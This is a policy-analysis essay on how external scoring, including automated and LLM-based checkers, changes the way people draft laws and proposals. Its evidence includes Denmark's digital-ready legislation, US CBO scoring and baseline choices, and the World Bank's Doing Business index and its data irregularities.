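That evidence also arrives slowly, and each round of retraining needs a new batch of drafts written for the current checker. Some retraining methods reach a looser, randomised kind of stability, but *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that earlier results of this kind required deploying many models, with more needed to get closer to stability. A website can update its model every night, but a legislature that takes five years to learn whether its rules work could manage only two rounds in a decade.

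### Neglecting what the score leaves out

A score can also make rules worse when nobody games it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity and writing, so they favored a fixed salary. The paper shows when a fixed salary is better.

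In their model, a worker divides attention between equally tiring tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. The worker doesn't mind working up to a point, and will do that much for a fixed salary. For example, a drafter might willingly spend 40 hours on a rule. The ministry asks for 10 hours on definitions and 30 on finding out whether factories can comply, and the drafter has no reason to object. If the ministry then adds a bonus for the checker's score, which depends only on definitions, the drafter will spend all their time on definitions because only that work raises the bonus. They may work 50 hours instead of 40, but they will spend none of them with the factories. If a rule is worthless unless somebody has talked to the factories, the best bonus is zero, even if the checker measures definitions perfectly.

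When the tasks are not perfect substitutes, the best reward for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the unmeasured task becomes more costly as the worker does more of it. The reward should be smaller, perhaps even negative, if the tasks compete for attention (C₁₂ is positive), and larger if one makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative). The second case applies to a drafter who finds it easier to define "suitable equipment" after visiting a factory, and it resembles the condition for real improvement that Kleinberg and Raghavan found.

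The definitions in this story may be excellent. An auditor who only rechecked them would confirm the score and miss the problem, so an independent audit has to look at the work the checker leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs so that one person does the easily measured tasks and someone else does the rest. A ministry could use the checker's score to judge the clerk who repairs cross-references but not the official who consults the factories.

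Like Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, this one depends on drafters caring more about the score than about the rule. Nobody has fitted this model or the models of gaming and retraining to data on people who draft rules for an automated checker.

### Effort, exposure and cheap text

The main objection to this argument is that gaming takes work and can go wrong. A drafter who invents a cost estimate has to make it plausible and may face an angry minister if someone checks it.

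Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add this possibility to the game between Jury and Contestant. Their applicant can reach the pass mark honestly, at a cost C, or by faking, at a cost G. The institution detects a fake with probability p, and an applicant who gets caught ends up worse off by Δ than one who gets away with it. Faking pays only if

G + pΔ < C

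If passing is worth the trouble at all, an applicant will fake when faking, including the expected penalty, costs less than earning a credential. In one example, earning a credential costs 0.6, inventing a figure for one's assets costs 0.2, and getting caught costs 2. With a 5% chance of detection, faking costs 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes. With a 40% chance, it costs 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The break-even chance of detection is 20%.

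An LLM that made faking effortless would raise the break-even chance of detection from 20% to 30%, so deterrence would be harder but still possible. If the LLM also halved the effort of the honest route, a 15% chance of detection would be enough. As with filler definitions, the effect depends on whether the LLM speeds up faking more than honest work.

The penalty matters just as much. An agency usually sends a weak draft back for revision, and the drafter tries again. If getting caught only means losing the pass, Δ falls from 2 to 1, and the agency has to catch 40% of fakes, or 60% once faking takes no effort. It could audit more, but auditors also accuse honest people. Because of these false accusations, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show, more auditing helps only until there is just enough to deter gaming, and beyond that it does harm. They add that an institution that doesn't bear the harm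 of false accusations will prefer severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer milder penalties and more detection.

Exposure works best against false statements. An auditor can check an invented cost estimate against the agency's records, but a circular definition isn't false, and its author can say they meant well. Hardt and colleagues define gaming as the use of methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules". The reply is therefore strongest for checkable claims by people who will face the same reviewers for years, such as an agency's own lawyers, and weaker for vague text from someone who submits only once.

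An institution's own decisions can also change how hard gaming is. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) cites evidence that lax oversight makes it easier. Once one circular definition has passed, colleagues can copy it with no effort. A calculation based on how hard gaming is at launch may therefore be too optimistic a year later.

Effort can also deter fakes and signal care at the same time. If careful drafters find it easier to write a thorough text than careless ones do, a thorough text is evidence of care even when nobody audits it. Economists call this a costly signal. LLMs threaten it, and the best data come from job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for coding jobs. Before LLMs, a noticeably more tailored proposal (by one standard deviation) raised a worker's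 chance of getting the job as much as lowering the bid by $26, and tailoring predicted whether the worker would finish the job successfully. After LLMs spread, tailoring no longer predicted this. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that on the same platform, the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52% after an AI writing tool arrived, and employers turned to work histories instead.

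Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written applications carry no information, and found that employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a model fitted to data from before LLMs, so they estimate the possible effect on hiring rather than measure an actual change. Draft rules differ from cover letters because their readers can study the text itself as well as treat it as a sign of the author's ability. But a reviewer who takes a twelve-page impact statement as a sign of diligence is relying on the same kind of signal as those employers.

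AI can increase wasted effort even if the length of an impact statement still shows which agencies are careful. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, models senders of high and low ability, and assumes that AI saves more effort for the weaker ones. Suppose a pass is worth 12 units of effort to any agency, and a page of impact statement takes a careful agency 1 unit and a careless agency 3. Careful agencies can set themselves apart by writing just over four pages, since a careless agency would need more than 12 units to match them. With AI, a page takes a careful agency 0.5 units and a careless one 0.8. Careful agencies now need just over 15 pages to set themselves apart, so their total effort rises from about 4 units to about 7.5, even though each page takes less.

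Vaccari's senders can also offer evidence that AI can't easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. For a rule, that might be a test run at three factories. This helps in his model, but not always. When institutions can check more of this evidence, the company selling the AI tool sometimes changes the tool's design and prices to serve weaker senders instead of stronger ones, and the institution learns less.

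## The case that checkers narrow what rules can say

A drafter who would never game a checker may still write worse rules because of it. Suppose a ministry wants to help families who cannot reasonably afford a funeral. The checker flags "reasonably" as vague, so the drafter replaces it with a limit on last year's taxable income. The new rule is clearer and easier to apply, but a widow whose income collapsed three months ago gets nothing because her income last year was above the limit.

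Some people think that honest substitutions like this one do more harm than cheating. A drafter can defend each of them, and an auditor who looks for tricks will find none. Over the years, though, counts, dates and entries in public registers would replace words like "reasonable" and "fair" in laws, along with the professional judgement those words call for. The drafter may have talked to every family concerned and still leave out whatever doesn't fit a register, which is different from the neglect that Holmstrom and Milgrom described.

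### Why laws contain vague words

The classic account of vague words in law is in *The Concept of Law* (1961), by the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. He imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor, and a dictionary can't settle the question. Hart called this feature of language "open texture". A general word has a core of clear cases and a fringe where somebody has to choose whether it applies.

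He gave two reasons why lawmakers can't get rid of the fringe. They can't foresee every combination of facts, so they haven't fully decided what they want. Until a child turns up with a toy car, the council has never had to weigh a quiet park against children's fun. Defining "vehicle" as anything with a motor and wheels would decide the toy car's case without anyone having weighed the two.

Hart thought every legal system has to balance the need for some vague terms against people's need for rules they can follow without asking an official. So his argument counts mainly against a checker that treats every vague term as a fault, since such a tool pushes all drafts toward precision, whatever their subject.

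Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar who studies computing, extends the argument to law that computers apply. She argues that law protects people partly because it is written as ordinary text. A citizen can dispute an official's reading of a text, and a court can fit old words to a new situation. A programmer, however, has to fix the interpretation in advance. Laurence Diver, another legal scholar, adds that someone who reads a rule can hesitate, take advice, or even break it and defend the decision later, whereas software applies the rule as soon as it receives the facts. He calls this computational legalism.

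Both papers are mainly about software that carries out the law, whereas a checker only reads drafts. Their arguments apply to a checker when it favours drafts that software could later carry out. Denmark has run this kind of check since 2018, though with human checkers.

### Denmark's digital-ready laws

The Danish policy grew out of administrative failures, one of which Olsen (2024) describes in *Leveraging the process of legislative drafting as a stepping stone*. Five public bodies with 2,300 staff used to collect debts owed to the state, and the government decided to centralise the work and automate much of it. Each type of debt had its own interest rate, time limits, fees and rights of appeal, and the records were incomplete. The new computer system was due in 2007 and arrived in 2013. Collection stopped in 2015 because errors in the system meant that officials might be acting unlawfully,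 and in 2017 the government decided to scrap the system.

In January 2018 all the parties in parliament agreed that new laws should be "digital-ready", and since July of that year ministries have had to assess whether their bills are. They use seven principles:

1. simple and clear rules
2. digital communication
3. the possibility of automated case processing
4. uniform concepts and reuse of data
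5. secure data handling
6. use of existing public IT systems
7. prevention of fraud and errors

The third principle matters most here. The Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Guidance on digital-ready legislation* illustrates it by contrasting "majority of the year", which leaves room for interpretation, with "more than 250 calendar days per year", which does not. But the two phrases set different thresholds. On an ordinary reading, 183 days is a majority of the year, so someone with 200 days would meet the first test and fail the second. The agency chose the example only to illustrate clear wording, but it also shows how easily a change made for clarity can change who qualifies.

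The guidance leaves room for judgement. It recommends discretion in decisions about a child's contact with divorced parents, for instance, and suggests that ministries write fixed criteria for ordinary cases and leave officials to judge the rest. Its control questions include whether the ministry has explored ways to "minimise discretion" and whether officials will still use discretion where citizens' rights require it. But a ministry that departs from a principle has to explain which considerations it is protecting and why it can't protect them within the principles. Following the principle requires less explanation, which gives a drafter with a deadline a reason to choose fixed criteria.

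The checker is a secretariat of officials that has had four or five full-time staff over the years, according to *Digitaliseringsklar lovgivning i Danmark* (Røhl, Plesner and Motzfeldt, 2025). It screens the government's legislative programme, asks for the bills that look relevant and sends the ministry recommendations, ideally before the public sees the draft. Its advice isn't binding, and Røhl and colleagues know of no ministry that has faced a sanction for a poor assessment. Ministries are supposed to submit bills six weeks before public consultation, but in the 2019–20 session only 10 of 100 arrived on time.

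Two of the agency's own success stories show how available data can shape a rule. Large farms have to report their fertiliser use, and the law defines "large" by area of farmland instead of revenue because land registers and subsidy applications record the area. Area may well be the better test anyway, since fertiliser use probably depends more on a farm's fields than on its sales. In city zones that ban polluting lorries and vans, the available technology also influenced who pays the fine. Cameras can read a number plate but can't identify the driver, so the law makes the owner liable unless the driver accepts responsibility.

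### What the agency's figures measure

By February 2024 the secretariat had screened more than 1,200 draft proposals and taken more than 500 of them through further consultation. Olsen, who heads it, reports that ministries adapted the proposal in more than three-quarters of the cases on which the secretariat advised. That is about 375 proposals, a little under a third of all the drafts screened. The agency's latest review, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Afdækning af indsatsen for digitaliseringsklar lovgivning* (2025), finds that ministries adopt about 80% of the recommendations in whole or in part.

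These rates are high for voluntary advice and show that a checker without formal power can change drafts, but not that the drafts lost discretion. Many recommendations concern the explanatory notes attached to a bill rather than the rule itself. Figures in the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Ensuring that legislation is digital-ready* (2020) imply that 21% of the first 118 bills drew remarks only on how the ministry had described the effects of implementation. Remarks about the principles could also amount to a request for a fuller description. In one case the secretariat suggested that a ministry explain whether it would notify people whose applications it had declared invalid, which protects citizens without reducing anyone's discretion.

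The Danish Agency for Digital Government's official *Evaluation of the effort to make legislation digital-ready* (2021) provides more direct evidence. The share of consulted bills that met the automation principle rose from 9% in 2018–19 to 31% a year later, the largest rise for any principle. But the earlier annual report describes the same 9% as the share of bills that the secretariat had singled out for complying. The increase could therefore come from more automatable rules, better explanatory notes or a secretariat that singled out bills for praise more readily.

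The secretariat was also evaluating its own work, and its officials judged whether ministries had followed their advice. The surveys were small. Responses came from 8 senior officials, 36 drafters, and 30 organisations and researchers. Half of the last group thought the policy had helped at least somewhat to make digitisation respect citizens' legal certainty, and a third saw little or no effect. The evaluation included no count of the provisions in which a fixed criterion had replaced someone's judgement.

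Comparisons between drafts and final bills would miss some of those provisions anyway. According to the 2025 review, the share of bills that need recommendations is falling, and Olsen reports that interest groups have begun to use the language of "digital-ready" in their own contributions. The agency reasonably takes this as a sign that people have learned the principles. But if drafters now avoid an open term from the start, no draft will contain it and the secretariat will have nothing to record.

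### What the critics found

Plesner and Justesen's *The Double Darkness of Digitalization* (2022) draws on official documents and 19 interviews with managers, lawyers and technical specialists. They conclude that one main purpose of vetting laws is to reduce the need for professional discretion, applications and face-to-face meetings. This is close to the agency's stated policy. They are more concerned that nobody clearly decides which judgements to give up.

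A mathematician told Plesner and Justesen that he and a policymaker had worked out a model in a series of meetings, after each of which they would try something and review it ten days later. He also said that lawyers had no chance of understanding the mathematics. Choices about data and proxies in such models can affect what citizens receive. A legal adviser described software developers who find a law expensive to program and ask whether someone could "just change the law a bit". Plesner and Justesen found no ill will or attempt to hide anything, but responsibility was so spread out that each group assumed another was handling the political questions.

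Their interviews took place from 2017 to 2019, many of them before the policy began or in its first year. The interviews show how a rule can lose its flexibility without anyone choosing that, but not how often this happens.

In *Danish Digital Design and the Gradual Erosion of Technology Neutral Administrative Law*, Gøtze (2024) questions the Danish legal doctrine that digitisation changes how officials administer the law but not its content or citizens' rights. He thinks this doctrine is no longer fully justified, because ministries now "pre-cook" the wording of laws for the software that will apply them. He warns that the law may lose some of the flexibility that the rule of law requires, and that simpler categories may not fit the variety of people and companies they cover. His legal evidence comes from the 2018 agreement, parts of Danish tax law and the parliamentary ombudsman's recommendations,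 and he doesn't claim to have counted the people who lose out.

### The early pension

The most detailed case is a Danish pension that politicians designed around objective criteria from the beginning. Before the 2019 election, the Social Democrats promised early retirement to people who had started work young, and called it a genuine right for anyone who met the criteria. Their campaign featured Arne Juhl, a 59-year-old brewery worker, and Danes still call the scheme the Arne pension. In 2022, people could retire one year early if they had spent 42 years in the labour market by the age of 61, two years early with 43, and three years early with 44.

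Someone still has to count the years, even for a rule that looks ideal for software. The law mainly uses contributions to ATP, a compulsory supplementary pension, as a proxy for time worked. For an adult, half of a full annual contribution counts as a year of work from 1971 to 1977. From 1978 onwards, two-thirds counts as a year and one-third as half a year. But employers paid no ATP contributions for workers under 18 before September 1977, so the main data source omitted the teenage jobs of some of the people the pension was meant to reward.

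The law needed further rules for them, and others for apprentices, the self-employed, people who had worked abroad and parents on leave. The ministry also issued an executive order, a more detailed regulation under the law, that added 64 sections on how to earn, calculate and document the years.

Small details could then change how much credit a person received. When someone has no ATP record for a period, officials can estimate their hours from old earnings. In one case they used a conversion rate of 36.21 kroner for late 1977 instead of the correct 32.84. If the rate works as an hourly wage, an adult who earned 4,500 kroner a month would be counted as working 124 hours at the wrong rate and 137 at the right one. The wrong rate would give that person one month of credit instead of one and a half, because the higher amount required at least 130 hours in a month.

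In 2023 the national appeals board published a ruling on five disputed cases and corrected the pension authority's reading of the rules in all five. In one case, the board accepted an employer's statement and average wages in the building trade as evidence and found that the applicant was entitled to the full three years. The cases show that officials still had to use judgement under a law meant to need little of it. They had to decide whether a document proved that someone had worked in 1977, though not whether his working life had been hard enough. The five appeals were chosen to clarify the law, so they can't show how often the authority went wrong in ordinary cases.

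Røhl and colleagues conclude that the situations the law had to cover were too complicated for simple, objective rules. The case also shows that the seven principles can conflict, because making the criteria objective took so many exceptions that the rules were no longer simple. As evidence about checkers, the case has two weaknesses. The Social Democrats wanted objective criteria for political reasons before the secretariat saw any bill. The process was also rushed, as the public consultation lasted two weeks and the government introduced the bill on the day the consultation closed. A slower process might have produced a better law with equally objective criteria.

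### Text outside the checker's view

*Prompt Governance?*, published in 2026, argues that inspecting text regulates what can be read, not what operates in practice. The pension illustrates the problem. Applicants' entitlements depended partly on the 64 sections of the executive order, and at the time of the 2021 evaluation the secretariat didn't comment on draft orders. Entitlements may also depend on how programmers build the calculations into software, which reviewers of bills don't see either. A ministry can therefore simplify a bill by moving the difficult parts elsewhere. A checker that reads only the bill will record an improvement, although applicants face the same complexity as before.

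Contracts may develop differently, because the people who write them expect an opponent. In 2026 the legal scholar Hoffman asked whether contracts will become more detailed or vaguer once AI can be used to attack their wording. Either is plausible. Suppose a supplier promises delivery "within a reasonable time". The buyer can use software to argue that almost any delay is unreasonable, so the supplier lists the permitted causes of delay, such as storms, strikes and port closures. The buyer then uses the software to look for a cause that the list omits, perhaps a failure of the customs computers. The supplier may now be worse off, because a court could infer that the parties left that cause out on purpose. In the next contract, the supplier might go back to "reasonable" and trust a judge to recognise a good excuse.

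If that happens often, attacks by AI will make contracts vaguer, and the answer to Hoffman's question will be the opposite of what the narrowing view suggests. A lot depends on who settles the dispute, because a vague term protects the supplier only if the judge or arbitrator reads it sensibly. Parties who expect a machine to read the contract literally have more reason to spell everything out. A checker that flags vague terms would also push them towards detail, even where a vague term would protect them better.

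### The reply: judgement can be arbitrary

Defenders of clear criteria point out that "reasonable" means whatever the official on duty thinks it means. Two widows with the same income and bills may get different answers from two offices, and the one who gets the worse answer can't easily prove that anything went wrong. With a published limit, she can work out the result before she applies and point to any mistake the office makes. Fixed criteria also leave less room for prejudice. Gøtze accepts that digital-ready laws promote equal treatment and make administration more efficient.

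In Denmark, public authorities used to decide for themselves what information they needed before excusing someone from a compulsory online service, so a person could face different rules at different offices. Since 2023, an exemption from the state's digital mail has been enough to get excused, provided the law allows another way to deal with the authority. The new criterion is easy to check automatically, and it helps people who struggle with software.

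Speed can matter as well. During the pandemic, parliament gave 1,000 kroner to everyone who had received certain benefits in April 2020, and the authorities paid 2.2 million people in eight days. Anyone the registers had missed could apply separately, so the law combined a fixed rule for most people with individual attention for the rest.

The reply is strongest for decisions like these, where people largely agree on what should count and the records are good. It is weaker when relevant facts are missing from the records, as with the widow's recent loss of income. A rule that treats her like everyone else who earned the same last year is consistent, but it relies on an income figure that is out of date.

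LLMs may also weaken the argument that checkers narrow what rules can say. The Danish principles assume software that needs strictly objective criteria, whereas an LLM can produce a plausible decision from a word like "reasonable". Drafters who expect an LLM to apply their rule have less need to replace the word with a number. Hildebrandt would still object, because a system trained on past decisions tends to repeat them and she wants people to be able to challenge its conclusions. Drafters would also still be pressed to remove vague terms if the institution had told its checker to mark them as defects. An LLM can apply that instruction to every draft, whereas a ministry can telephone one of the five Danish officials and explain why a term should stay.

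### What would count as a net loss

Losing discretion is harmful only if the fixed criterion serves people worse than the officials did. Suppose 1,000 families apply for the funeral grant. When officials judge what a family can reasonably afford, they get 120 cases wrong, because some officials are too strict and others too lenient. With an income limit, they apply the rule perfectly, but the rule itself gives the wrong result for 150 families, 30 more than before. If the officials had been getting 200 cases wrong, the same limit would have been an improvement. None of the Danish studies measured how many cases were decided wrongly, either under discretion or under a fixed criterion.

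An independent audit could estimate both. A panel of experienced caseworkers would take a random sample of cases from before and after the change, review each family's full circumstances and decide who should have received the grant, without knowing the office's decisions. Appeal statistics are a poor substitute. If an appeals board can only consider whether officials applied the limit correctly, the widow will lose her appeal, and her case will appear in the statistics as a correct decision.

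Researchers would also have to show that the checker caused the change. They could compare the secretariat's drafts with the final bills and sort the edits into those that only expanded the notes, those that clarified the wording and those that replaced a judgement with a criterion. To detect the open terms that drafters now avoid from the start, they could count such terms in similar laws from before and after 2018, or compare the political agreements behind the bills with the text that ministries wrote.

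The Danish Agency for Digital Government hopes that objective rules will free specialists to spend longer on difficult cases, such as those about a child's welfare. If caseworkers get that time, a somewhat cruder rule for funeral grants may be worth it. If ministries use the savings to cut staff instead, families on the wrong side of the limit will lose out without any benefit to the children.

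## Do proposals change when an outside body scores them?

Danish ministries changed many of their bills on advice they were free to ignore. Ignoring it had few consequences for them, so we can't learn from Denmark what proposers do when a score decides something they badly want. We can learn that from older cases: US budget rules, the World Bank's ranking of business regulations, White House review of new rules, and shareholder votes on executive pay. People did the scoring in all of these, mostly by applying known criteria to a written text. The cases are therefore fairly good evidence of whether proposers respond and what they alter, but much weaker evidence of how strongly an AI checker would influence them.

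### Expiry dates in US tax law

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that works for Congress, estimates how much a bill would add to federal deficits, usually over ten years. The estimate is only advice, but the Senate's Byrd rule can make it decisive. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, while a "reconciliation" bill needs only a simple majority. The Byrd rule limits what a reconciliation bill may contain. Among other things, it lets any senator object to provisions that would increase deficits after the period the bill covers, and waiving the objection takes 60 votes. If a bill covers ten years, the estimate for year eleven can therefore determine whether a party with 51 seats can pass it.

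The 2017 tax act shows how drafters respond to official cost estimates. The Senate committee's first draft made its tax cuts for individuals permanent. Less than a week later, a revised draft ended most of them after 2025 but kept the corporate rate cut permanent. That year's budget plan allowed the bill to add up to $1.5 trillion to deficits over ten years, and the official estimate was $1.46 trillion.

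Drafters also moved money between years. The 2017 act required companies, from 2022, to spread their deduction for research spending over at least five years instead of taking it all at once. Companies still got the whole deduction, but later, so tax receipts rose inside the ten-year window and part of the gain reversed afterwards. In 2025 Congress brought back the immediate deduction for research done in the United States. A 2001 tax act let companies pay a September instalment in October, which moved about $33 billion from one fiscal year to the next without changing how much tax anyone owed.

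This evidence is about as direct as it gets, because it comes from comparing drafts with the rules they had to satisfy. The expiry dates can be defended in ways the October instalment cannot, so it is harder to say whether they were gaming. A tax cut that ends in 2025 costs less than a permanent one, but only if it does end. Republican leaders said in 2017 that they expected a later Congress to extend the cuts, and in 2025 Congress did. Still, the limit probably kept the act smaller than its sponsors wanted, and the expiry date forced a new debate eight years later.

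### Changing the baseline

By 2025, extending the 2017 individual tax cuts had become expensive. CBO measures a bill against a baseline, a projection of what would happen without the bill. By law, the baseline had to assume that the cuts would expire, so extending them counted as a new cost. Senate Republicans asked for a second estimate against a "current policy" baseline, which assumed the cuts would continue. Lindsey Graham, the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, adjusted the baseline.

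The Congressional Budget Office's June 2025 letter, *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance*, shows the effect most clearly. Senator Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, had asked whether the tax part of the bill would add more than $1.5 trillion to deficits by 2034 and whether it would increase them in any later year. Measured against the ordinary baseline, it would do both. Measured against Graham's baseline, the same provisions reduced deficits slightly and added nothing after 2034, so the Byrd rule's test for later years did not prevent the cuts from being made permanent.

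Estimates for the whole bill moved in the same way. The CBO estimated that the bill would add $3.3 trillion to deficits (Bloomberg Government, *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says*, 2025) and that the final law would add $3.4 trillion (Washington Examiner, *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits*).

| Text that CBO scored | Ten-year effect if the 2017 cuts would have expired | Ten-year effect if they would have continued |
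|---|---|---|
| Tax part of the Senate bill | adds nearly $3.5 trillion | saves $0.3 trillion |
| Whole Senate bill | adds nearly $3.3 trillion | saves $0.51 trillion |
| Final law | adds $3.4 trillion | saves $0.37 trillion |

In each row, the text is identical, but the choice of baseline changes the score by about $3.8 trillion, far more than any of the drafting tricks of 2017 did.

The new baseline has a reasonable defence. A family whose tax rate stays the same doesn't get a tax cut, and CBO's ordinary baseline already assumes that many large spending programmes will continue past their expiry dates. Russ Vought, the White House budget director, accused critics of misleading the public by "not assuming the continuance of current tax law", in a post carried by the Daily Caller News Foundation. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a budget watchdog, considers the ordinary baseline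 more appropriate in *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt*. Its figure is higher because it includes interest.

Costs can go uncounted when a temporary tax cut is first scored as expiring and later scored as permanent. Suppose a tax cut costs $100 billion a year. Congress enacts it for five years, and the estimate is $500 billion. Congress then extends it for ten years, and the extension is scored as costing nothing because the baseline assumes the cut will continue. The tax cut costs $1.5 trillion over the fifteen years, but the scores used for the votes counted only a third of that. Treating the cut as permanent from the start would have counted the later years at the first vote, and using the ordinary baseline, which assumes the cut expires, would have counted them at the second.

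The 2025 law still sets expiry dates for some new tax breaks, including those for tips and overtime pay, which end in 2028. CBO estimated that making ten of the law's temporary provisions permanent would add another $858 billion to deficits, according to the American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*. If a future Congress uses the current-policy baseline again, it can extend these provisions without any of that cost appearing in the score it chooses to follow.

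CBO made no known error in this episode. It calculated and published both figures and explained the difference. An audit of its arithmetic would have found nothing wrong, because the proposers had changed what the arithmetic was used for. Someone similarly decides which existing rules an AI checker compares a draft with and which instructions it follows. Ascher's worry about staff who cue a model towards the answer they want is the same problem on a smaller scale. Merkley could compare two figures, but an agency that runs one checker with one set of instructions gets only one result.

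Drafters looked for favourable wording long before they had software for it. Schneier and Sanders (2023), in *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, describe how a lobbyist might automate the search: one model writes a very large number of small amendments, a second estimates what each is worth to the client, and a third plans how to get the best ones passed. They called this hypothetical but thought the components already existed. Their system would look for profitable amendments that readers won't notice. A drafter could as easily use it with a model of the official score to find the version that appears cheapest.

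### The Doing Business index

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report scored countries on their business rules. For each topic, such as starting a company or getting a construction permit, local lawyers and accountants estimated how much time and money a standard imaginary firm would need to comply with the rules as written. With few exceptions, anything that cut time or cost raised the score. A rule's benefits for workers or the environment did not affect it. The Bank published its first full ranking in 2006, and the report eventually covered 190 countries.

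Governments responded openly to the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) looked at English-language press stories from 2016 in which high-ranking officials from 26 countries mentioned the index. For half of those countries, someone had publicly committed the government to a particular rank. An Indonesian minister said his ministry had written a regulation "to respond to a survey by the World Bank". In February 2008 Albania's government sent the Bank's reform unit a draft law on protecting investors, and parliament passed it unanimously a month later. Sending the Bank a draft is close to what an agency does when it runs a draft through a checker before publication. The Bank's team received over 160 queries from governments in a single year.

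India went furthest in fitting its proposals to the index. Narendra Modi promised to take the country from 130th place to 50th and later to 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, the industry department published 46 proposals that followed the index's components almost exactly. One of the changes cut the time needed to register a business from 27 days to one. The central government, which had been writing proposals to raise India's score, then began ranking the country's states on how well they carried out a 98-point plan.

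Politicians had some reason to care about their country's rank. Doshi and colleagues gave 150 American investment professionals the same economic facts about an unnamed country and varied only its rank. On a seven-point scale, those who saw a rank of 130 were about a point less willing to recommend investing than those who saw no rank. Seeing a rank of 30 made no clear difference compared with seeing none. This experiment suggests that the incentive was mainly to avoid a bad rank.

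To find out whether governments chose reforms with the ranking in mind, the researchers compared countries that had a committee using the Bank's indicators with those that did not. Their model is roughly

rank next year = 0.99 × rank this year − 0.55R − 0.41RC − 0.99C + constant and year effects

Each reform a country made, after subtracting any steps backwards, went with a gain of about half a place in the ranking if the country had no committee and almost a full place if it had one. The committees seem to have been good at finding reforms that would improve a country's rank.

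That is suggestive, but the list of committees dates from 2015 and nobody recorded when they began. Keen reformers may have been more likely to set one up. They may also have made larger reforms, which the data would not show because they count every reform as one, whatever its size.

Doshi and colleagues also tested whether the rules for starting a business improved faster after the full ranking appeared in 2006. All four measures improved. After accounting for the existing trend, they found further drops of about 5% in cost and 2% in the number of procedures, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. Waiting times and capital requirements showed no clear break from the trend. The Bank had been publishing data since 2002 and lists of the best and worst countries since 2005, which would make any break in 2006 harder to detect. The statistics alone are not enough to show that the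 index changed laws, but the case is strong when they are combined with what ministers said and did.

### Shorter rules and actual practice

By 2014, half of all countries required fewer than six procedures to start a business, compared with 13% in 2002. That is an improvement if the purpose was to shorten the rules. Doshi and colleagues take no position on whether the reforms were good, and compare them to teaching to the test.

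The main reason for doubt is that the *Doing Business* index measured rules as written, and firms often didn't follow them. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compares the index with the World Bank's own surveys of firms' actual experience. In India in 2014, a construction permit should have taken about 180 days according to *Doing Business*. Firms that had obtained one reported 33 days on average, with some waiting a day and others a year. Across countries, the two sources had little or no correlation. The paper concludes that firms in many countries operate by "deals", in which the outcome depends on whom the owner knows or pays as well as on the law.

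A government can gain a better score by shortening a procedure that well-connected firms were already skipping. The text becomes simpler, but those firms notice no difference. This counts as gaming even though nobody has lied, and the drafters may sincerely believe they have helped.

The comparison doesn't prove that this is what usually happened, because it compares countries at one time and doesn't follow firms before and after a reform. Simpler rules might also help for a reason the index didn't measure. Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett (2010), in *Deals versus Rules*, found that in Africa heavier procedures left more room for deals, and that firms which avoided the official costs still paid to avoid them. Kar, Pritchett and colleagues (2019), in *Doing business in a deals world*, found a weak link between written rules and firms' experience, and an even weaker one in states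 that struggle to enforce their laws. In the weakest states, the link reversed where rules were strict. Stricter rules there went with more firms getting permits quickly, apparently because officials and firms worked around the rules. Shortening the rules in such a place could lead people to follow the law again.

A checker that reads only drafts has the same limitation. The World Bank had been collecting firms' own reports all along, and these were the closest thing *Doing Business* had to an independent audit.

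### Pressure on the people who keep the score

The ranking put pressure on the Bank as well as on governments. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), which the Bank commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale, reconstructed what happened from documents and interviews.

In October 2017 the draft report put China 85th, down from 78th, because other countries' scores had improved more than China's. The Bank was asking its members for more capital at the time, and Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about the ranking. Aides to the Bank's president asked staff to test the effect of adding Hong Kong's data, which would have put China 70th. The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled that out for political reasons. Staff then considered counting only the better of China's two surveyed cities, but that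 would have lifted other countries too.

Finally, a small group searched the data for answers that were open to some "reasonable question" and that they could change without affecting other countries. They had earlier declined to give China full credit for a law on secured loans, but now gave it more credit. This and two other changes raised China's score by almost a point, and the published report ranked it 78th. Georgieva rejected the findings about her role. Machen and colleagues didn't accuse Chinese officials of doing anything improper.

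Two years later, the draft list of top improvers had Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. A manager sent someone to check Jordan's reforms, and that person reported that the data were correct. The team then raised Saudi Arabia's score until it passed Jordan. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on topics the report covered, and the same manager had predicted in a speech there that the advice would improve the country's ranking. The investigators thought such contracts could look like a "pay-to-play scheme". Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict because they are paid by the companies whose bonds they rate.

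The World Bank (2021) ended the report on 16 September 2021, after nearly two decades.

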